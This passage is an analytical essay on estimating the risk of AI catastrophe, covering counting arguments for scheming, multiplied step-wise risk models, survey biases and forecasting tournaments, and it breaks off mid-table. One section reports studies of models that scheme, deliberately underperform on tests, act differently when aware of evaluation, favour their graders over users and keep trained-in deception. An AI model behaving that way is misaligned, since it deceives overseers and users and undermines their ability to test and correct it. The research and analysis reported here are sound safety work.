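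Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, similarly compares counting arguments to creationist calculations of the odds of a protein forming by chance. Those calculations leave out natural selection, which modifies proteins that already function. Developers likewise start from human data and earlier AI systems rather than picking a mind at random. This is a good reason to reject the claim that an AI's goals will almost certainly be hostile. It doesn't show that training leads to good goals, because a process can be far from random and still produce something its designers did not want.

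Counting the possible goals can show how strongly training must select among them. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal that earns a high reward. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps could overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million. But the steps help only if they remove schemer-like goals faster than the others. If both kinds earn the same reward and nothing else about gradient descent favors either, the ratio will still be 2^100 to one after a million steps.

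Working out what the steps favour requires knowledge of training. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training may settle on a simpler, undesirable solution even when only the intended behaviour fits the data perfectly. The content of the data also has effects that counting possible goals would not predict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a finding that models trained on documents about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) become more likely to do it.

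### Deception in real models

Researchers now have evidence from AI systems themselves. In 2024, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research showed that leading models could scheme in controlled settings, as it recalls in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). In 2025, it worked with OpenAI to measure how well training could reduce scheming. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (September 2026) that concerns about scheming were no longer confined to thought experiments.

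These findings do not all concern scheming in Carlsmith's sense. *Scheming in the wild* uses the word for any covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, including deliberate underperformance on tests. A model can do this without planning to gain power. Experiments designed to reveal scheming can also show that a model is capable of it without showing that ordinary training makes models inclined to scheme.

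Hubinger pointed to experiments in which he and his colleagues trained models to behave deceptively. Further training removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones. This is evidence that deception can survive training, but it is weak evidence about how often deception would arise by itself.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured their grader's preferences over users' instructions as training by reward continued. This is evidence against the view that training instils exactly the intended goals. But wanting a good grade is one of the specific goals that Carlsmith lists for AIs that are not scheming, so the result does not support the idea that training picks from a vast range of long-term goals.

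The same work found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated, which makes a clean test result less informative. If a schemer would pass a test 95% of the time and an honest model 99% of the time, a pass favours honesty by a Bayes factor of only 1.04. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* warns that tests of current models cannot reveal what the next generation will do, and leaves open whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default.

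A credence of 0.1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 999. If the evidence since early 2024 is 20 times as probable on the view that training readily produces schemers as on the view that it almost never does, the credence rises to about 2%. Reaching Carlsmith's 25% would require a factor of 333, which is hard to justify when so much of the evidence comes from settings built to elicit deception. But 0.1% is also hard to defend, because it required great confidence about how gradient descent shapes an AI's motives, and experiments have since found models that deceive, recognise tests and favour their graders over their users.

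## Multiplying guesses about the steps to an AI catastrophe

Scheming does not have to end in catastrophe. Developers might notice it in time, or the AI might try to take power and fail. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, people often break the outcome into steps like these, guess the probability of each step and multiply. The multiplication is valid only if each probability takes the earlier steps as given. For three steps A, B and C:

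P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose a guest will miss a wedding only if an airline cancels both today's flight and tomorrow's. The airline cancels one flight in ten on this route, but a cancellation today probably means a storm. If that raises the chance of a cancellation tomorrow to 50%, the guest has a 5% chance of missing the wedding. Multiplying 10% by 10% would give only 1%.

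### Six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems beyond human control will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. These systems would make plans, understand how power would help them succeed, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

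| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still seem attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
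| This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation | 95% | 5.1% |

He gave the third premise only 40% partly because training might remove many tendencies to seek power, and testing should reveal many of the rest. He gave the fifth 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the defeat of humanity.

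In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Forecasts made in 2026 suggest that 65% was too low for the first premise. But raising that premise to 100% would bring the product only to 7.9%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about later steps too. He never claimed much precision. His central estimate had varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and using low or high values for all the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%.

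One objection is that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the result. Someone who gives every step 90% gets 53% with six steps and 28% with twelve, even if the extra steps are almost certain. To check for this, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak reassurance, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he also argued that asking a single question can hide how many things have to go wrong. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle how many steps to use.

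### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity might survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
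- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy humanity.

They treat these as four layers of protection and ask how likely all four are to fail. Each probability assumes that the earlier layers have failed. Their definition of destruction covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They consider a period of a few thousand years.

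| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

Cappelen and colleagues find problems with every layer. AI is attracting large amounts of money and talent, a ban would need worldwide agreement, and powerful AI systems may compete with people for resources. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. For example, a 0.1% chance of failure each year gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over 1,000 years.

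They conclude that the risk is at least 5%. To put it lower, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving humanity must also give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75%. This is a useful test of an optimist's beliefs, although someone who gives the plateaus 90% needs just over 50% from the other two. Rapid progress in AI has made such confidence in a technical plateau harder to defend.

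In the commentary *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Kate Vredenburgh (2025) notes that this approach reverses the usual reasoning, because it starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity. That shifts the burden of proof to people who expect survival. The form of the calculation stays the same, because destruction still requires a chain of events in which no scientific barrier, ban, alignment or oversight prevents it.

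### Even odds at every step

Someone who knew nothing about these steps might give each a probability of 1/2. Carlsmith's six premises would then imply a risk of 1/64, or 1.6%, and the four survival stories a risk of 1/16, or 6.25%. The second figure is four times the first only because it comes from two fewer steps.

Both figures are low because both models treat catastrophe as conjunctive, meaning that several things must all happen to bring it about. An outcome is disjunctive if any one of several things would be enough. Survival is disjunctive in these models, because preventing any one of the steps prevents the catastrophe.

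*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that this framing may bias estimates downwards. It recommends asking how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose that would take four steps: researchers must find a reliable way to control powerful AI, every leading developer must adopt it, it must keep working as AI improves, and governments must stop anyone from building AI without it. If each step has a probability of 1/2, humanity has a 6.25% chance of reaching safety.

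| What the steps lead to | Number of steps | Risk with 1/2 at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 6 | 1.6% |
| Catastrophe | 4 | 6.25% |
| Safety | 4 | up to 93.75% |
| Safety | 6 | up to 98.4% |

The last two figures are upper limits because humanity might avoid catastrophe by luck without ever reaching safety. Even so, a person with no relevant knowledge can make the risk look tiny or overwhelming by choosing which outcome to divide into steps. An argument for either figure therefore needs evidence that the outcome depends on those steps, as well as evidence about each step.

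### When one failure makes another more likely

In *What are the odds?*, the philosopher Marco Grossi (2025) argues that the survival-stories model gives too low a risk when every layer has even odds. The best tools for overseeing powerful AI may be other AI systems, which would also have to be aligned. He splits oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and assigns each 25%, half of the original 50%. If alignment fails, the methods that need it fail too. This leaves oversight with a 25% chance of success and raises the risk to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%.

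Grossi then adds a third kind of oversight, a ban on research into powerful AI. If both the ban and alignment have failed, only one of the three kinds can still work. Its share of the 50% is about 17%, which raises the risk to 10.4%.

He is right that one failure can make another more likely, but his figures depend on another partition. If there were ten kinds of oversight and nine relied on layers that had already failed, the same method would give 11.9%. The original 50% was also meant to be the chance that oversight works after everything else has failed, so someone who had already allowed for the loss of AI overseers would have no reason to lower it.

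An attempt to add one layer can damage another. In one of Grossi's scenarios, an AI accident prompts a push for a ban, and research funding dries up. A powerful AI emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself, and researchers have only outdated tools for overseeing it. He compares this with nuclear power, where accidents may have held back research into safer reactors. He uses the term "option uncertainty" for doubt about what a choice will lead to. If a failed ban cut the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 30%, the risk would rise from 6.25% to 8.75%. This effect is easy to miss with a single figure for oversight, because the figure has to apply whether or not anyone tried to ban powerful AI.

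### Averaging uncertain risks

The calculations so far use one probability for each step. Alex Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that uncertainty about those probabilities matters a great deal. The essay takes its method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each premise in a version of Carlsmith's argument that assumes AGI has been invented. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe.

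Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of all the results was 1.6%. Assigning even odds to each of six premises gives the same figure, but this is a coincidence.

Low answers have a large effect on a product. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% cannot raise it again. But the headline figure also depends heavily on the choice of average. The arithmetic mean of two numbers is half their sum, and the geometric mean is the square root of their product. If a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%:

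- Arithmetic mean: (0.1% + 50%) / 2 = 25%
- Geometric mean: √(0.001 × 0.5) = 0.022, or 2.2%

Bates took the geometric mean of the odds and converted it back to a probability, which would give 3.1% in this example.

Critics objected that the arithmetic mean is the right probability for betting. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 ships for $100 each. Half have a 0.1% chance of sinking and half have a 50% chance, but the insurer can't tell which are which. It should expect 501 ships to sink, or about 25%. If it charged $2.20 per ship, in line with the geometric mean, it would collect $4,400 and expect to pay out $50,100.

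Uncertainty about independent steps does not by itself reduce the risk when the results are combined with the arithmetic mean. Suppose two steps each have a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their arithmetic mean is 25%, the same as 50% × 50%, but their geometric mean is 9%. The arithmetic mean of Bates's 5,000 results was just under 10%, about six times the headline figure.

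Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds was a reasonable way to combine forecasts, but called this a weak preference. Bates thought it more important that any single average hides the spread, and compared the problem to buying a house with a 10% chance of fire each year, then learning that the chance is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise. The buyer should find out who did the wiring, because the two cases call for different precautions.

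This is a good argument for investigating further. But a buyer who must decide on insurance before finding out still faces a 10% chance of fire, so the critics are right about betting. The spread in Bates's results also reflects disagreement among 42 people, so it doesn't follow that the true risk is probably below 3%.

Bates acknowledges that the method works badly when steps depend on each other, because it draws each answer separately. Suppose the two steps in the earlier example both depend on how hard AI is to control, so their probabilities are either both 10% or both 90%. The product is then equally likely to be 1% or 81%, and the arithmetic mean rises from 25% to 41%. The geometric mean stays at 9%, so it doesn't reflect the dependence.

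### Paths left off the list

Carlsmith describes his 5% as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could occur even if some of his premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also leaves out catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse AI they control.

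Bates also points out that the model considers only one AGI. Containing the first one may not help to contain the next. If ten systems each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%.

Leaving out ways to survive has the opposite effect. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung gives the example of a world with many superhuman AI systems that do not share human goals but prevent each other from taking over. He suggests using stories of destruction to find a lower bound on the risk and stories of survival to find an upper bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

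This check is sensible, but it works only if the probabilities within each story are sound and both estimates concern the same outcome. Carlsmith's 5% can't serve as the lower bound for the survival-stories model without adjustment, because it covers the years to 2070 and the model covers thousands of years.

Grossi shows that adding an entry for "other ways to survive" helps little, because the result depends on what that entry is assumed to contain. Giving it a 50% chance of success halves the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. If it contains four separate possibilities, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.4%. Grossi calls doubt about whether the list is complete "state-space uncertainty". He concludes that nobody can give the overall risk a definite number or range, only a figure that assumes some value for the unknown entry.

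In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their model gives an upper bound on the risk and are happy to add Dung's case as a fifth survival story. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. Such a list will probably include the real reason. But people can write that list because they have seen many friends miss parties, whereas nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI.

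## Asking experts and the public for probabilities

Researchers can also ask people directly how likely an AI catastrophe is, instead of estimating separate steps. The median answer has ranged from 1 in 30 million to 25%, depending on whom they asked and how they worded the question. Part of that range reflects real disagreement about AI. Another part may arise because people who are unsure move towards an even split among whatever alternatives the question brings to mind, a tendency psychologists had measured years earlier.

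### The pull towards an even split

In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, and asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions concern the same event, but the first suggests two alternatives (Sunday will be hotter or it won't) and the second suggests seven, one for each day. People's answers leaned towards an even split among the suggested alternatives, which gives 1/2 for the first wording and 1/7 for the second.

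In their first study, 94 people answered three such questions. When the wording suggested the longer list, 49% of answers matched an even split over that list, compared with 19% when it suggested two alternatives. The bias also appeared when people had some relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant, people gave the applicant a median 40% chance of success if the wording suggested two alternatives and 23% if it suggested ten.

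Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of these studies with 603 Americans recruited online. The effect sizes below are differences between the two groups' means, measured in standard deviations. The original study reported the results for its first three questions together, so they share one figure.

| Question | Even splits suggested | Median answers in 2025 | Effect size in 2003 | Effect size in 2025 |
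|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one day of seven | 1/2 or 1/7 | 24% or 15% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Sports | 1/2 or 1/7 | 20% or 15% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Business | 1/2 or 1/30 | 10% or 5% | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Weather, five days of seven | 1/2 or 5/7 | 60% or 71% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Job offer | 1/2 or 1/10 | 70% or 50% | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The business result was too weak to distinguish from chance, and the sports result passed one statistical test but not another. A study of choices failed to replicate. In 2003, 23% of people chose the riskier of two options when its wording suggested even odds, and 11% when it suggested worse odds. In 2025, the figures were 21% and 24%. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, which is fair for stated probabilities, but there is much less evidence that the bias changes what people do.

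Many people also ignored the suggested division. Of those who read the two-way question about one day's weather, 34% answered within five points of 1/7 and only 19% within five points of 1/2. People asked whether AI will cause human extinction have no list of possibilities as familiar as the seven days of the week, so they may find it harder to avoid thinking of two outcomes.

Risk analysts face the problem whenever they list events and ask experts to divide 100% among them. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Robert Clemen found the bias in five studies. One asked business students which school would come first in a magazine's next ranking. The median probability for Wharton was 30% when the list had six entries, including Wharton and "none of the above", and 60% when it had two, Wharton and everything else. The two-entry list still named the other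 schools, so the students had not just forgotten them. People who knew more about a subject showed less bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some.

The bias also affects questions that have a known answer. In an experiment on ten flips of a fair coin, 308 undergraduates divided 100% among "0–4 heads", "5 heads" and "6–10 heads". Their mean answers were 34%, 33% and 33%, although the correct figures are 38%, 25% and 38%. The probability of getting no heads is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. The undergraduates' mean answer was 2.2% when "no heads" was one of eleven alternatives shown, and 4.3% when they considered it alone. Answers about an unfamiliar danger deserve even more suspicion, since people overstate a small probability this much even for a fair coin.

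Financial incentives do not remove the bias. In experimental markets, traders bought and sold assets that paid out if, for example, the temperature in Münster fell within a certain range. The prices implied a 35% chance of 20 to 23.9 degrees and a 50% chance of a higher temperature, for a total of 85% for 20 degrees or more. Traders who could only bet on 20 degrees or more as a single range priced it at 71%. According to The Journalist's Resource's *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, the researchers found the same pattern in 153 markets on economic statistics and in horse-race betting.

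Letting people answer with a range helps only partly. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) reports that ranges also shift with the suggested division of the possibilities, although some people widen their range to cover the answers that both divisions would give.

### Correcting the answers

If the bias has a regular form, an analyst may be able to remove it. In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008), Clemen and Canan Ulu model a stated probability as a mixture of the person's underlying belief and an even split. With n alternatives and a weight w on the belief:

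stated probability = w × belief + (1 − w)/n

Suppose an engineer thinks a project has a 5% chance of finishing in its first year and a 20% chance of finishing in its second, which makes 25% for finishing within two years. The analyst asks about each of these as a yes-or-no question, so n is 2. If w is 0.8, every answer is 80% of the belief plus 10 points:

| Question | Belief | Stated probability |
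|---|---|---|
| Will it finish in the first year? | 5% | 14% |
| Will it finish in the second year? | 20% | 26% |
| Will it finish within two years? | 25% | 30% |

The analyst sees only the last column. The answers for the separate years add up to 40%, 10 points more than the answer for both years together. In this model, that excess equals the amount the even split adds to each answer, so the analyst can recover the engineer's beliefs exactly by subtracting 10 points from every answer and dividing the result by 0.8.

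Clemen and Ulu call their evidence for the method preliminary. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) applied a similar model to two sets of answers from experts. They had to allow for a further bias, people's tendency to give answers close to their previous ones. Some bias persisted even in carefully designed questionnaires, so they recommend correcting for it afterwards.

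The correction is least useful for very small probabilities. If the engineer believed the project had a 0.1% chance of destroying the building, the engineer would state a probability of 10.08%. Most people would round that to 10%, and the correction would then give zero. If they rounded up to 10.5% instead, the correction would give 0.6%, six times the actual belief.

*Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) models a person who wants to report probabilities close to their beliefs but also prefers to stay noncommittal. Their best compromise is to report probabilities proportional to each belief raised to a power λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 1/2, a person with a 30% credence that Sunday will be the week's hottest day, and equal credences in the other six days, will report 40% for Sunday when the alternatives are "Sunday" and "another day", but 21% when each day is listed separately. With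 the same λ, a person with a 0.1% credence in a catastrophe will answer 3% to a yes-or-no question. Nobody has measured λ for questions about AI catastrophe, so an analyst who hears "3%" can't tell how much to lower it.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found how unstable such small probabilities can be when it surveyed 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The institute then showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president, and asked them to answer by completing the phrase "1 in X".

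| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The two answers about AI differ by a factor of 600,000. People may associate percentages with events that could easily go either way, such as elections, and long odds with lotteries. But the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, and the examples alone may have lowered the answers. To separate the two effects, researchers could show one group the lightning example as 0.0003% and ask for a percentage. They could show another group only common events and ask for odds.

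The low answer is not obviously more accurate than the high one. It implies that extinction by AI is less likely than a random newborn becoming president, and very few respondents can have worked that out. Most of them probably had no settled credence for either method to measure.

An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts, who had usually thought about the question before, and among people used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect one thousandth as large would be a factor of 600, enough to turn an expert's 3% into 1 in 20,000.

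### Tournaments and surveys

The most thorough attempt to get considered answers is the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts in four stages from June to October 2022. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. Participants explained their reasoning and could earn money by persuading each other.

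The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Views also varied within each group. Among the AI experts, a quarter said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds over months of discussion.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% in the sceptical one. The institute traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

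Larger surveys can give inconsistent results. AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers in 2022 about human extinction caused by AI, and the median answer was 5%. When it asked about extinction or a similar disaster caused specifically by a failure to control AI, the median was 10%, although this is only one of the ways in which AI could cause such a disaster. Different researchers answered the two questions, and the answers were so coarse, with many around 5% and 10%, that a few people could have moved the median from one to the other.

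In February 2026, 59 attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security gave answers with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The summit is a meeting of people who lead work on AI safety and other existential risks.

| Group | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates, using odds | Extinction caused by AI | 1 in 30 million |
| Sceptical forecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 0.1% |
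| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% |
| College graduates, using percentages | Extinction caused by AI | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 3% |
| Concerned forecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 25% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% |

The 2026 figure doesn't show that experts have become more worried since 2022, because the summit's survey covered a broader outcome and most people who attend such a meeting already consider these risks serious. The institute also chose the members of its 2023 groups because they disagreed. The median from any of these groups depends mainly on who is in it.

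### Judging forecasters by their record

One way to choose between 0.38% and 3% is to trust whichever group has predicted better. The institute has since scored the tournament's shorter-range questions. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated progress in AI. For example, experts had given an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad when they did, in July 2025. Todd's review of more recent forecasts also found that superforecasters were further off than AI experts.

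These results weaken one piece of advice in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who trusted the tournament's numbers should prefer those of the superforecasters, because experts in a subject tend to forecast worse than trained forecasters. The superforecasters did worse than the experts at predicting the speed of AI progress, but underestimating how quickly AI would improve doesn't necessarily mean underestimating how dangerous it is.

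Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that any record of ordinary forecasts could show who is right about extinction. Suppose Ana and Ben both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and that these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Ana always states the true probability. Ben does the same but never goes below 1%, so he overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before Ana was 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion if they were scored by squared error.

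Those totals assume that Ana and Ben forecast different events, so either could score better by luck. If they forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough by either measure. That is still far more than anyone makes, so the objection holds for ordinary track records.

A test of only rare events would reveal Ben's overestimates much sooner. If he gives 1% to each of 1,000 independent events whose real probability is one in a million, his forecasts imply that about ten will happen, but almost certainly none will. If 1% were correct, the chance of none happening would be only about 1 in 23,000. Such a test could therefore show whether a forecaster generally exaggerates small risks. It would be less useful for judging forecasts of AI extinction, because a person can be well calibrated about floods and bankruptcies without knowing anything about the motives of future AI systems.

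The essay also suggests that scoring rules encourage forecasters to exaggerate. A forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk might state the high end of their range to avoid the logarithmic score's unlimited penalty for giving 0% to an event that then happens. But forecasters get the best expected score by stating the average. A forecaster who thinks that a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should say about 0.5%. That may look like exaggeration, but it is the right probability for betting, just as it was for the insurer who could not tell safe ships from dangerous ones.

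Selection is a more serious source of bias. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophes are more likely to take up forecasting them. A shared bias in election forecasts would become obvious after a few elections, but forecasts of extinction never get that correction. The institute partly avoided the long wait for outcomes by rewarding participants for predicting each other's forecasts, but this can't correct an error they all share. Now that the medians are public, future participants could also do well by staying close to them.

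### Should governments use the numbers?

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, deriving the number from a reliable theory, or having a good record on comparable questions. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how impact frequency changes with size, and can use nuclear test data to calculate how much dust would darken the sky. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparable events. None of these provides much evidence about whether developers will lose control of an AI more capable than they are.

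Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these forecasts in public policy, where officials have to justify the burdens they impose, but accept that the forecasts may be useful to researchers and companies. Justification matters most when a policy burdens some people more than others. For example, a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download would mostly hurt the people and companies that rely on such models. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

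A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would increase it. The reader added that a policy required to make sense if the risk is negligible should also be required to make sense if the risk is high. This is a good reply, and it shows that rejecting the numerical estimates is not by itself a reason to leave AI development unrestricted.

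Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of it by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. This presumption is reasonable, but governments do not apply it everywhere. Drug companies, for instance, must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. The presumption also gives little reason to oppose measures that restrict nobody, such as paying for safety research.

Another reply is that people already rely on subjective probabilities of events that can't be repeated. A company can go bankrupt only once, yet its share price depends partly on how likely investors think that is, and banks and governments take the price seriously. So a probability can be useful without a long series of identical cases. The comparison is weaker as a defence of estimates of AI catastrophe, because investors have seen many other companies fail. They also lose money if they misjudge a bankruptcy,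 whereas a researcher who overstates the risk of extinction faces no comparable loss.

Another reader objected that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk. A single probability of catastrophe does not show this, because it already includes a guess about what governments and companies will do, and better forecasting would not solve the problem. It is easy to calculate the risk from asteroids if nobody intervenes, but there is no obvious equivalent for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as a normal part of building a good product.

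Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating their assumptions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people at a Harvard event how likely AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment if its development continued unimpeded. A second question could ask for the probability under a specific policy. Suppose someone answers 10% and 7%. If Clemen and Ulu's model is right, an even split between two outcomes adds the same amount to both answers, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The difference of three percentage points may then be more reliable than either answer, although it still depends on a guess about what the policy would achieve.

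### How people read "p(doom)"

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His statements came weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public, and many people took them as a blunder or as marketing. Well-known figures had given similar numbers for years. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, for example, had estimated a 10–20% chance that AI would cause human extinction.

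Axios attributes the alarm partly to a difference in language. People at AI companies can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people elsewhere compare it with the risk of boarding a plane, and nobody would board one with a 10% chance of crashing.

If the 10% is a credence, the public is reading it correctly, because a person with a 10% credence in a disaster should take it as seriously as a known 10% chance of it. If the number only means "nobody knows", it isn't a credence, and the speaker could as easily have said 1% or 30%. The comparison with planes is still misleading, because an aircraft engineer's 10% would rest on tests and past crashes, which would give everyone else good reason to adopt the same figure. Hubinger's number is mainly evidence of what one well-informed person believes.

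Public figures' estimates of AI catastrophe also differ in the outcome and the period they cover. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while the tournament's covered the rest of the century. A constant risk of 10% per decade would amount to about 54% by 2100, but someone who expects most of the danger to come within ten years could give nearly the same figure for both periods.

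People who agree on a probability can still disagree about whether it is high. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate was about a thousand times lower.

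## Using a range instead of a single probability

Someone who thinks the evidence about AI cannot justify 10% over 1% or 30% could give a range instead. Defenders of imprecise credences hold that this is sometimes the right response to thin evidence. By giving a range, the person declines to say which number inside it is right. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, stresses that the range is not a margin of error around a better number that the person would reach with more thought.

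Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person would have a single probability even when evidence is thin. In his well-known example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody has statistics on such bags, and the case has no obvious symmetry that would let us split belief evenly. Any single probability that the next object is toothpaste, such as 54%, looks unjustified, and giving a range from 10% to 80% seems more honest.

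### A set of probability functions

The usual model of an imprecise credence is a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a single probability to every claim. *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) compares the set to a committee that decides by unanimous vote. A person thinks rain is more likely than not only if every function in the set gives it a probability above 50%. When new evidence arrives, the person updates each function separately by Bayes's rule.

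Suppose a factory makes coins with every possible bias, and someone picks up one of them. One function in the person's set treats the coin as if it had already landed heads once and tails nine times, which gives heads a probability of 10%. Another treats it as if it had landed heads nine times and tails once, which gives 90%. The rest lie in between. Adding the real tosses to these imaginary ones narrows the range:

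| Tosses so far | Coin known to be fair | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
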